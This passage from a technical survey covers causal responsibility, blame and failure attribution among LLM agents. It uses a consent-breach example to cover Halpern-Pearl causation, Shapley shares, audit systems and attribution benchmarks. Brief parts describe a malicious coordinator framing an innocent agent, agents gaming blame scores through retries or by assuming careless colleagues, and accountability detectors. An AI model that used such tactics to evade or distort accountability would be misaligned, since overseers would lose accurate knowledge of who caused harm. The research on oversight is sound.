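Halpern and Pearl used such models to define an actual cause. They kept the but-for test but let the analyst apply it under a contingency, which is a change to some of the other variables. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if:

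1. Both the action and the outcome happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome happens with the action but not without it.
3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary.

The first reviewer's approval is an actual cause because the outcome depends on it in the contingency where the second reviewer refuses the file. The second reviewer's approval is an actual cause for the same reason.

A further clause of the second condition excludes Billy. His throw would matter if Suzy hadn't thrown, but in fact his rock never hit the bottle. The clause requires the bottle to break under the contingency even when the analyst restores facts like this one, but the bottle doesn't break if neither rock hits it.

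If the mailer had started sending as soon as the first approval arrived, the second reviewer, like Billy, would not be a cause. But the model only produces this result if it has a variable for which approval released the file. Without that variable, both approvals count as causes in the model.

The definition has three versions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed the strictest, in which a contingency can only hold variables at their actual values. Under this version, the two approvals together are one cause, and each is part of that cause but not a cause by itself. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

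### Degrees of responsibility

An election won by 11 votes to 0 has eleven actual causes, as every vote would be decisive under some contingency. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish these voters from those in a 6–5 election, where each winning vote was decisive as things stood. They define an action's degree of responsibility as 0 if it isn't an actual cause, and otherwise as:

1 / (k + 1)

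Here k is the smallest number of other variables that the analyst has to change before the outcome depends on the action. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. The customer-list case gives:

| Agent | What has to change first | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
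| Mailer | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| First reviewer | The second reviewer refuses | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second reviewer | The first reviewer refuses | 1 | 1/2 |

Each degree measures how close an agent came to being decisive, not its share of a total, so these degrees correctly add up to 3.

The measure also works for the insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, where three agents each removed one of four exceptions and the insurer needed three exceptions to escalate. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2, regardless of the order of the decisions, because an analyst has to reverse one other decision before reversing the agent's own changes the outcome.

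### Why the data agent gets none

The data agent returned the file, and without the file there would have been no mailing. If the model had a variable for returning the file, the data agent would be a but-for cause with degree 1. So would the partner firm, which wanted the list.

The data agent gets zero because the model compares each agent's conduct with what the rules required of it. The data agent was required to return the list with an accurate warning, and it did. Replacing its conduct with rule-following conduct therefore changes nothing, so it can't be a cause in this model.

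*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reaches a similar result by assessing causation and duty separately. The audit system uses signed records of agents' messages to report which duties applied to each agent, whether the agent breached them, how far its conduct caused the outcome, and how serious the harm was. An agent is culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the harm. The data agent would appear in the report as involved but not culpable.

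Without this separation, an attacker could frame an innocent agent. For example, a malicious coordinator could leak only the lists that arrive with a warning, which would make the data agent's honest warning a but-for cause of every leak. Du and Chen tested attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's causal involvement rose to 1 in all of them, but Audita never found it culpable. They also prove that the system never finds an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties, assuming that nobody has stolen the agent's signing key.

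### Blame depends on beliefs

An agent's degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility. The analyst lists the situations the agent considered possible before it acted, multiplies the probability of each by the agent's degree of responsibility in it, and adds the results.

Suppose the mailer was certain that it had an order and an approval, and thought there was a 5% chance that consent was missing. If consent was missing, sending the file had degree 1 for the breach. If not, there was no breach to be responsible for. Its blame is:

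0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05

The coordinator had received the warning. If it was certain that consent was missing but thought the mailer had a 30% chance of catching the problem, its blame is 0.7. The two agents have the same degree of responsibility, but the coordinator has 14 times as much blame.

An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome can differ greatly from its degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 because none of them knows who has the live bullets.

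Oddly, this definition lets a reviewer halve its blame by assuming that its colleague is careless. Suppose a reviewer has the same 5% suspicion and is certain that the order will go ahead. If it expects its colleague to approve the file, its own approval has degree of responsibility 1/2 and its blame is 0.025. If it expects its colleague to refuse, its own approval would be decisive, so the degree is 1 and its blame is 0.05.

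An agent may also get a low blame score because it didn't know something it should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the blame for the patient's death is zero. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and measured the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high given what the doctor should have believed. Similarly, if the mailer had looked up the consent flags as its duty required, it would have been certain that consent was missing, and its blame would be 1 rather than 0.05.

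The choice between these two standards matters more than the exact percentages. The second is also easier to apply to a language model. Nobody can read the mailer's credence from a log, and a probability it states when asked is only another output. But a log with an inputs field shows what information the mailer had, and the company's records show what it could have looked up.

Neither version measures intention. If the coordinator knew that consent was missing, its blame is the same whether it left out the warning carelessly or to hide the lack of consent.

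### Shapley shares

A company that wants to divide a cost among several agents, or among the vendors that supplied them, needs shares that add up to 1. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides them. The calculation starts with all four agents behaving as they did, then switches them one at a time to doing their duty until the breach no longer happens. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its switch is the one that prevents the breach.

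Four agents can switch in 24 orders:

1. The coordinator goes first in 6 orders and the mailer in another 6. Either one prevents the breach immediately.
2. In the other 12 orders a reviewer goes first, which changes nothing because the other approval is enough.
3. In those 12 orders, the second to switch is the coordinator in 4, the mailer in 4 and the other reviewer in 4. Whichever it is prevents the breach.

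The coordinator gets the credit in 6 + 4 = 10 of the 24 orders, so its share is 5/12. The mailer's share is the same. Each reviewer gets the credit in 2 orders, for a share of 1/12.

A reviewer has half the coordinator's degree of responsibility but only a fifth of its share. The degree depends only on the easiest contingency, in which the other reviewer refuses. The share depends on how often this happens before the coordinator or the mailer has prevented the breach, and it seldom does.

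Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares also treat large groups differently. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a voter on the winning side has degree 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election, although the voter in the larger election may feel less responsible. The voter's Shapley share is 1 in the first election and 1/100 in the second.

The calculation assumes that switching an agent always has the same effect, but a language model may act differently each time it runs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates the effects by rerunning the agent many times from a chosen step and comparing the outcomes. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of about 0.455 each (half the true total of 0.91). Testing one step at a time, with the other still wrong, makes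 each step look fully responsible. Shah calls this double-counting, which is fair if the numbers are meant to be shares, but a degree of responsibility is supposed to treat each step as fully responsible in this case.

Rerunning from an early step also redraws every random choice that follows, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where a redraw still significantly changes the outcome, whereas benchmarks for failure attribution usually target the earliest decisive error. The method also requires tools that an analyst can safely rerun, which excludes a mailer connected to real customers.

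*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow that actually took place, in which later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones wrote, rather than on hypothetical changes to it. This may be a good way to credit agents for a finished report, but it is less suitable for a breach because the company needs to know what would have prevented the breach.

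### Agents that react to one another

So far the model has treated the agents' choices as independent, but agents usually act on what others have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this case in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. This kind of process is a standard model of agents that act step by step, each with partial information, where chance also affects what happens. They turn the process into a structural causal model, so that an analyst can change one action and replay the rest with the same chance events.

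The earlier definitions have problems when agents react to earlier actions. In one example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action wouldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would then have poisoned the water at the second opportunity, so the analyst has to change both actions. The but-for cause therefore consists of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time, which makes no sense.

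The Halpern–Pearl definition handles this case but fails in another. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If the analyst holds the assassin's choice fixed, the victim would have lived had the antidote been in the wine, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

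Triantafyllou and colleagues propose starting from a but-for cause and counting an action in it as part of the actual cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative history. Otherwise, the action is part of the contingency. This makes the first poisoning the cause in the first example and clears the bodyguard in the second.

They also prevent an agent from lowering its degree of responsibility by having a backup plan. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, the first poisoning has a degree of only 1/2, because the analyst must also change the second action. Without the backup plan, the degree would have been 1. Agent software often retries an action until it succeeds, so a coordinator could halve its responsibility for a bad order by being set to repeat it. The 2022 paper does not count an agent's own contingency actions, so the degree is 1 with or without the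 backup plan.

To see how often the definitions disagree, Triantafyllou and colleagues analysed 250 simulated card games that a team of two agents had failed to win. In games where the team took 12 actions, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two actions in half the games, and the but-for test misclassified at least three in half the games. Correcting these errors changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by a maximum that ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. Because the paper judges misclassification by its own criteria, the experiment shows that the choice of definition matters but not which definition is right. The experiment also assumed complete knowledge of how each agent makes decisions, which nobody has for a language model.

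### Properties that no method can combine

If a company uses these scores to train or select its agents, they should also reward good conduct. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare methods with this in mind. Their "blame" ignores beliefs, so it is closer to causal responsibility as defined here. They start from a team's loss, the gap between its best possible average result and its actual one, and consider four properties:

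- **Efficiency:** the agents' scores add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally get equal scores.
- **Invariance:** an agent that makes no difference gets zero.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent's score doesn't rise when it switches to conduct that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.

They prove that no method has all four. The Shapley value has the first three, and an invented example shows how it violates the fourth. Suppose a mailing has these values for the company:

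| | Mailer checks consent | Mailer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful coordinator | 6 | 10 |
| Careless coordinator | 5 | 4 |

The best result is a careful coordinator and no delay for checks. But this coordinator is careless, so the mailer should check. With two agents, the mailer's Shapley score is the average of what the team gains by correcting the mailer first and by correcting it after the coordinator:

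- If the mailer checks, correcting it first gains nothing. Correcting it after the coordinator raises the value from 6 to 10. The average gain is 2.
- If it doesn't check, correcting it first raises the value from 4 to 5. Correcting it after the coordinator gains nothing, since the value is already 10. The average gain is 0.5.

The mailer's score is therefore four times as high when it protects the company from a careless colleague. An agent trained to minimise this score would learn to behave as if its colleagues were perfect. Similarly, in one of the paper's simulations, an agent that could override its partner's moves didn't get its lowest Shapley score when it had the correct model of that partner.

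Triantafyllou and colleagues propose an alternative, average participation. It takes the loss that each possible group of agents could have avoided, divides it equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over all groups. In the example, the mailer would score 0.83 for checking and 1.33 for not checking, which rightly gives it an incentive to check. However, when the mailer checks, the two agents' scores would add up to only 2 of the 5 points lost.

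Treating the breach as a loss of 1, and compliance with the duties above as the best the agents could do, the methods give these scores for the customer list:

| Method | Coordinator | Mailer | Each reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution (but-for) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
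| Average participation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/60 | 13/15 |

The Banzhaf index is like the Shapley value, but gives equal weight to every group of agents rather than to every ordering of them. Its total is 1 here, but can exceed the loss in other cases.

When the analyst is unsure how the agents make decisions, the blame scores are uncertain too. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest score consistent with the evidence, so that uncertainty never increases an agent's blame. They name this property after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But the scores account for less of the loss as the uncertainty grows.

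### Responsibility as the power to prevent

Other theories treat the agents as players in a game and identify those who could have prevented the outcome. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) call a group of agents strategically responsible if, at some point in the game, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The strategy must work in every situation that the group couldn't tell apart from the real one, and no smaller group may have had such a strategy.

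By this definition, the coordinator and the mailer are each individually responsible, and the two reviewers are responsible as a pair. The mailer is responsible even though it didn't know whether consent was missing, because refusing to send anything would have prevented a breach in either case. It would not be responsible if it had to send one of two files and couldn't tell which contained the 400 records, even though picking the other file would have prevented the breach. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a causal version of the definition that drops the knowledge requirement, and notes that this version corresponds exactly to the but-for test.

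The power to prevent a breach is too broad a basis for responsibility on its own, because the data agent could also have refused to return the file. Any agent that can stop work has this power, so this approach also needs duties that rule out excessive caution.

Under a stricter approach, an agent is responsible only if it had the power to bring about the outcome. In an example from *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a prisoner goes free only if a board lets a clemency request through and a governor then grants it. The governor can't free the prisoner without the board, so under one of the paper's definitions the governor isn't responsible for the release. No agent in the customer-list case could have guaranteed the breach from the start either, so none of them would be individually responsible under a definition this strict.

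Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to agents that might try to prevent harm and fail. Two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash is when some cars keep to their actual choice and the others do their best to avoid it:

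| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value then averages how much each car's refusal to brake adds to the risk:

- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The scores add up to 0.88 because a risk of 0.12 was unavoidable. Both cars made the same choice, but the first bears more responsibility because it had better brakes.

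A more capable agent doesn't always have a larger share than a less capable one. Suppose the first reviewer misses a consent problem 20% of the time when it opens a file, and the second misses it 60% of the time. Because one approval is enough, neither can reduce the risk unless the other also opens the file. If both are careful, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68, and each reviewer's share is half of the avoidable 0.32, or 0.16.

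Mu and Najib also add these scores to a logic for games with chance, so that a designer can check whether an agent's responsibility stays below a limit. The memory needed for this check grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though their method goes through every subset of agents. The scores evaluate strategies, which specify how likely each agent was to act in each way, so an investigator would have to estimate those probabilities before applying the method to a single log.

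### Omissions, orders and tiny contributions

Responsibility for an omission is hard to measure because many agents could have acted. Suppose nobody sends a report due within 72 hours, though any of five agents could have. One report would have been enough, so each agent's silence is a but-for cause with degree 1, and the Shapley shares are 1/5 each. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), which uses a temporal logic for finite traces, distinguishes making something happen from letting it happen. In this example, all five agents let the company miss the deadline, but no agent's silence was enough on its own to make the company miss it.

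A duty narrows down which agents are responsible. If the company had told the mailer to send the report, the mailer would have degree 1 and the others 0. Du and Chen apply this idea in Audita, which includes a variable for a missing action only if some agent had a duty to perform it. In a test on 74 simulated accidents where a machine struck a worker because nobody had ordered a halt, Audita attributed every accident to the missing order alone. Language models acting as judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the agent that had failed to order the halt.

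The formula also takes no account of orders. The mailer did what the coordinator told it to do, but both have degree 1. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on psychological theories of blame, notes that relations of command and obedience can affect people's judgments of both responsibility and blame, and that mitigating facts can reduce blame without removing responsibility. In Chockler and Halpern's scheme, an order can reduce the mailer's blame only through its beliefs, for instance if the mailer took the order as a sign that someone had checked consent. Audita labels an agent a conduit if it faithfully passes on what it received. The coordinator wouldn't qualify, because it left the warning out of the message.

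When many agents each contribute a little, the scores become very small. In a 1,001–0 election each voter has degree 1/501, and if a thousand agents each leaked one record, a company that acted only on high scores might act against none of them. Scores can also fail to reflect the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They propose weighting the variables, so that the first person's degree becomes 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. This works if either load alone would have broken the porch. But the porch in their example can hold 999 pounds, so it collapsed only under the combined load, and the weighted formula gives both people degree 1.

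### Does the choice of baseline decide the answer?

Every score in this section depends on what the analyst thinks the agents should have done. The table shows how the degrees of responsibility change with the duties, with Shapley shares in brackets:

| Duties | Coordinator | Mailer | Each reviewer | Data agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 1 (5/12) | 1 (5/12) | 1/2 (1/12) | 0 (0) |
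| The company's three rules only | 0 (0) | 1 (2/3) | 1/2 (1/6) | 0 (0) |
| The mailer needs only an order and one approval | 1 (2/3) | 0 (0) | 1/2 (1/6) | 0 (0) |
| The data agent must also remove records without consent | 1 (3/10) | 1 (3/10) | 1/2 (1/20) | 1 (3/10) |

The log is identical in every row, but the coordinator's share ranges from zero to two thirds. Du and Chen found the same effect in simulations. When they changed only the duties and kept the causal facts fixed, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents.

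The choice of definition also affects which method looks accurate. Du and Chen compared Audita with other methods on failures by language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. The scores' average distance from the correct ones was 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't see the right answers, 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a model judge. But Du and Chen defined the correct scores as Chockler–Halpern degrees combined with duties, which is what Audita calculates. By the same measure, the Shapley shares in the customer-list case would have an error of 2, although they correctly measure something else. The model judge's poor result is more informative, since it had to name a single culprit and at least 95% of the failures had joint causes.

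One reply is to put the baseline into the theory. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone can't capture people's judgments about causes, and adds a ranking of situations from normal to abnormal so that an analyst can disregard far-fetched contingencies. This makes the assumptions visible, but somebody still has to decide what is normal. Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that in the bodyguard example, a natural ranking leaves the victim's death with no cause.

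Du and Chen give a more practical reply, which is to register the duties in advance and attach them to every verdict. This prevents the company from choosing duties afterwards to suit the agent or vendor it wants to blame, though the duties themselves may still be wrong. If the coordinator had no duty to pass on warnings, a score of zero accurately reflects the company's rules, and the remedy is to change the rules.

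The equations also depend on factual assumptions that the duties don't determine. The example assumes the mailer would have removed the 400 records if it had received the warning. The company can test this by rerunning the mailer in a sandbox with the warning restored. If the mailer still sent all 5,000 records in 30 of 100 runs, passing on the warning would have prevented the breach only about 70% of the time.

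## Finding the responsible agent from a log

The scores in the previous section all start from an equation that states when the breach happens. A real log comes without one, so someone has to work out from the messages which step went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution: given the log of a failed run, name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. The usual definition of the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if somebody had corrected step *i*. The decisive step is then:

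i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

The responsible agent is whichever agent acted at that step.

### Who&When

The Who&When benchmark, which appeared in May 2025, made it possible to measure how well programs find the responsible agent from a log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes its 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents under an orchestrator, and 126 came from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task. Experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure through several rounds of discussion, relying on their judgment rather than on reruns.

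The benchmark came with three simple methods:

- **All at once:** a language model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Liao and colleagues give these accuracies:

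| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, assembled team | Step, assembled team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

Reading the whole log at once found the right agent in 103 of the 184 logs and the right step in only 23. On the assembled teams, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing would.

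The decisive step is harder to identify than the responsible agent, partly because a log has more steps than agents. A log may have five agents and fifty steps, and an agent that made one bad decision may have acted ten times. Early mistakes also tend to surface late. A wrong plan at step 3 can look reasonable until a search fails at step 40, and the failed search attracts the attention. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, split newer Magentic-One logs into thirds and found that a model correctly identified 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third but only 8% of those in the first.

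### Fuller logs and the first inevitable step

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, appeared in April 2026 and has 220 failed runs with complete inputs, the agents' settings and the software needed to run them again. Searching the complete logs, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent with 65.9% accuracy and the step with 30.3%. Accuracy fell to 54% and 17% without the inputs and settings, which is good evidence for recording each agent's inputs.

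TraceElephant also defines the failure step differently, as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier misses the error at step 7, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until then. Who&When attributes it to the agent that invented the fact, because correcting step 5 would have saved the run. Both benchmarks ask for the "decisive" step, but they can give different answers for the same log.

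People disagree even when they use the same definition. Before the three annotators of TraceElephant discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 on agents and 0.64 on steps, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Tracing errors and learning to recognise them

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA (October 2026), tries to separate an error from its later symptoms:

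1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. It follows the information back from the visible failure. A language model then reads those steps in order and marks where a deviation begins, spreads or gets corrected. Another check looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
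4. It selects up to two suspects from the chain of information and up to two from the loops.
5. A model judges whether repairing each suspect's step would have prevented the failure.

In the customer list example, EMFA would probably start at event 7, trace the order back to event 3, and find that the coordinator received the warning but left it out of the order. It would treat the mailer as having passed on the coordinator's error.

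In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) instead train a small classifier. It turns the text of each step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and then adjusts each vector using the neighbouring steps. It weights earlier steps, which show whether an action was reasonable, separately from later steps, which show the action's effects. It then combines the vectors for each agent's steps into one vector for that agent, and uses this to update the step vectors. The classifier outputs a probability of fault for every agent and every step.

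An August 2026 formulation of the problem allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. On Aegis-Bench, where a log can have more than one faulty agent, ASCon had an F1 score of 86.5 for identifying the faulty agents but only 31.8 for matching them with the right types of error. The test did not include identifying the faulty steps.

On another set of 790 test logs, called TracerTraj, where each log has one root fault, ASCon found the agent in 81.0% and the step in 63.3%. But these logs resemble the ones it learned from. On Who&When, without further training, its accuracy fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. Its scores were still useful as hints for a larger model. These are the results on all 184 Who&When logs, combining the two subsets where the papers report them separately:

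| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 56.0% | 12.5% |
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's scores | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |

The last two rows differ by three logs for the agent and two for the step, so they are effectively tied. EMFA did worse when Liao and colleagues tried it with newer models, perhaps because they had developed its prompts on GPT-4o. Methods have improved a lot since 2025, but the best still name the wrong agent in almost a third of these logs and the wrong step in more than half. That may be accurate enough to tell an engineer where to look first, but it is far too unreliable to justify suspending an agent or billing its vendor.

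### Counterfactual replay

The last stage of EMFA asks a model to imagine a corrected run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this isn't enough, because a finished log can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want the corrected run to take place. For event 3, this means:

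1. Restore the agents, files and databases to their state just before the order.
2. Replace the order with one that includes the warning.
3. Let the reviewers and the mailer continue, with the mailer connected to a dummy outbox.
4. Check whether the 400 records still leave.

Language models make random choices, so a rerun can end differently even without a correction. Canale and Soulis (2026) account for this in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which a single agent handles refunds, recalls and damaged stock. When the agent fails, another model reads the log and proposes one replacement action at one step. The agent continues five times from that action and, as a placebo, five times from its own original action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

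Only 103 of the study's 143 candidate runs were stable enough to use. The study excluded failed runs that succeeded in more than 20% of placebo reruns and successful runs that succeeded in fewer than 80%. On the 62 remaining failures, the best of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

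Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier, so the step where a repair succeeds isn't necessarily the earliest cause. They also found that diagnosing a failure afterwards and preventing it are different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the worst of five models at supervising the same runs live, where it could replace one action before knowing how the run would end.

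### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose the company reruns the mailing with the warning restored, and the breach disappears in 60% of the reruns. The true rate could still be quite different:

| Reruns | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

The company also needs reruns with the original order for comparison. With five of each, a difference must be at least as large as 4 to 0 or 5 to 1 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true rates are 60% with the warning and 30% without it, about 40 reruns of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 50% and 40%, it takes nearly 400 of each. Five were enough for Canale and Soulis because they averaged over 62 failures that almost never went away without a change, but an accusation is usually based on a single log.

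The failures in their benchmark have 66 steps on average, so testing every step this way, with 40 reruns of each version, would take more than 5,000 reruns per log. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would also make about three of 66 harmless steps appear to have caused the failure.

Some methods use a more lenient rule. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. If a run would succeed on 20% of fresh attempts anyway, then five replacements of an irrelevant step have a 67% chance of producing at least one success and making the step look responsible.

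*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) makes better use of repeated runs. It proposes running the agents onward from each step to measure the value of the log up to that point. If the mailing would comply with the consent rule in 90% of continuations from event 2 but only 10% of those from event 3, most of the damage happened at event 3. Unlike TraceElephant's definition, this doesn't require failure to be inevitable, which it rarely is because a language model could always do something unexpected.

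### Restoring the right state

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state the agents were actually in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed policy instead of a language model, so the environment was the only source of variation. Five copies of each saved state behaved identically to one another when they started from the same random seed, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

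Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they all shared the same mistake. Nor would checking the final scores, which matched the original in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend first rerunning the unaltered log and reporting how often the rerun matches the original. They found no such figure reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted language model, in which case the company would have to show that the restored system produces the same outcomes about as often as the original.

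Some states can't be restored. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. If the data agent had consulted a live consent database, a rerun a month later would use different records unless somebody had saved a copy.

Replay can also test explanations for an agent's conduct. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which an agent receives the same text from a different sender. The company could give the mailer the order from event 3 with another worker agent named as the sender. If the mailer then checked consent more often, that would be evidence that it had skipped the check out of deference to the coordinator.

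### Planted errors

Experts are slow and disagree with each other, so newer benchmarks create failures whose cause is already known. *Who&When Pro* (2026) produced 12,326 failed runs by replaying successful runs up to a chosen step and then injecting one error into each. The benchmark keeps an injected error only if it changes the outcome from success to failure (*ReCast*, 2026). *AgenTracer* (2026) used similar methods to build TracerTraj, the data on which ASCon did well.

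Labels from planted errors are more reliable than expert opinion, but planting an error can leave traces that let a program find it without understanding the failure. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), in one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the record of the agent's reasoning stops at the injected error, so a program could find the error by looking for where the reasoning ends. An error's position can also reveal it. Canale and Soulis cite an audit of earlier benchmarks in which always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In their own benchmark, a strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was forced to act at the last step.

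Planted errors also guarantee that there is one step to find, which natural failures don't. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay on 257 failed runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found a point of recovery in only 39.

### Adaptive Accountability

The largest simulation of this kind plants offenders rather than errors. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, ran two simple games with 10 to 100 agents, which are small programs that learn from rewards, not language models. In one game, agents request shares of a limited resource, and taking too much is a violation. In the other, they pay into a common pot, and paying too little is a violation. In two thirds of the settings, 5% or 10% of the agents turn faulty at step 200 of 2,000.

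The system keeps a running total for each rule:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ − δ)

Here Zₜ measures the current level of bad behaviour, μ is its normal level and δ is a small allowance for noise. Ordinary fluctuations cancel out, but a lasting rise accumulates until the total crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm.

To assign responsibility, the system connects two events if the earlier one helps to predict the later one. It then finds every path from an agent's actions to the violation and gives a path of length *n* the weight 0.8ⁿ. An agent's responsibility is its share of the total weight. If the mailer had one path of length 1 to the disclosure and the coordinator one of length 2, their weights would be 0.8 and 0.64, and their shares 56% and 44%. The formula therefore assigns more responsibility to agents that acted close to the violation, regardless of what information they had. The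 connections show only that one event helps to predict another, which is weaker evidence than a rerun.

Alqithami reports 87,480 runs, which tested nine methods in 324 settings, with ten random seeds and three repetitions. Only a ninth of the runs used the complete system. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps, with the middle half of delays between 39 and 177. When 10% of the agents were faulty, the agent with the highest score was an offender in 97% of the runs in which the system produced a score.

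This is much better than the 69% that EMFA achieves on Who&When, but the task is far easier:

- **Visible violations:** an agent that takes too much breaks the rule by its own action. No chain of messages is involved, so counting each agent's violations might work nearly as well.
- **Repetition:** the offenders can misbehave for up to 1,800 steps. The customer-list log has seven events and one disclosure, which would be over long before a detector with a typical delay of 71 steps raised an alarm.
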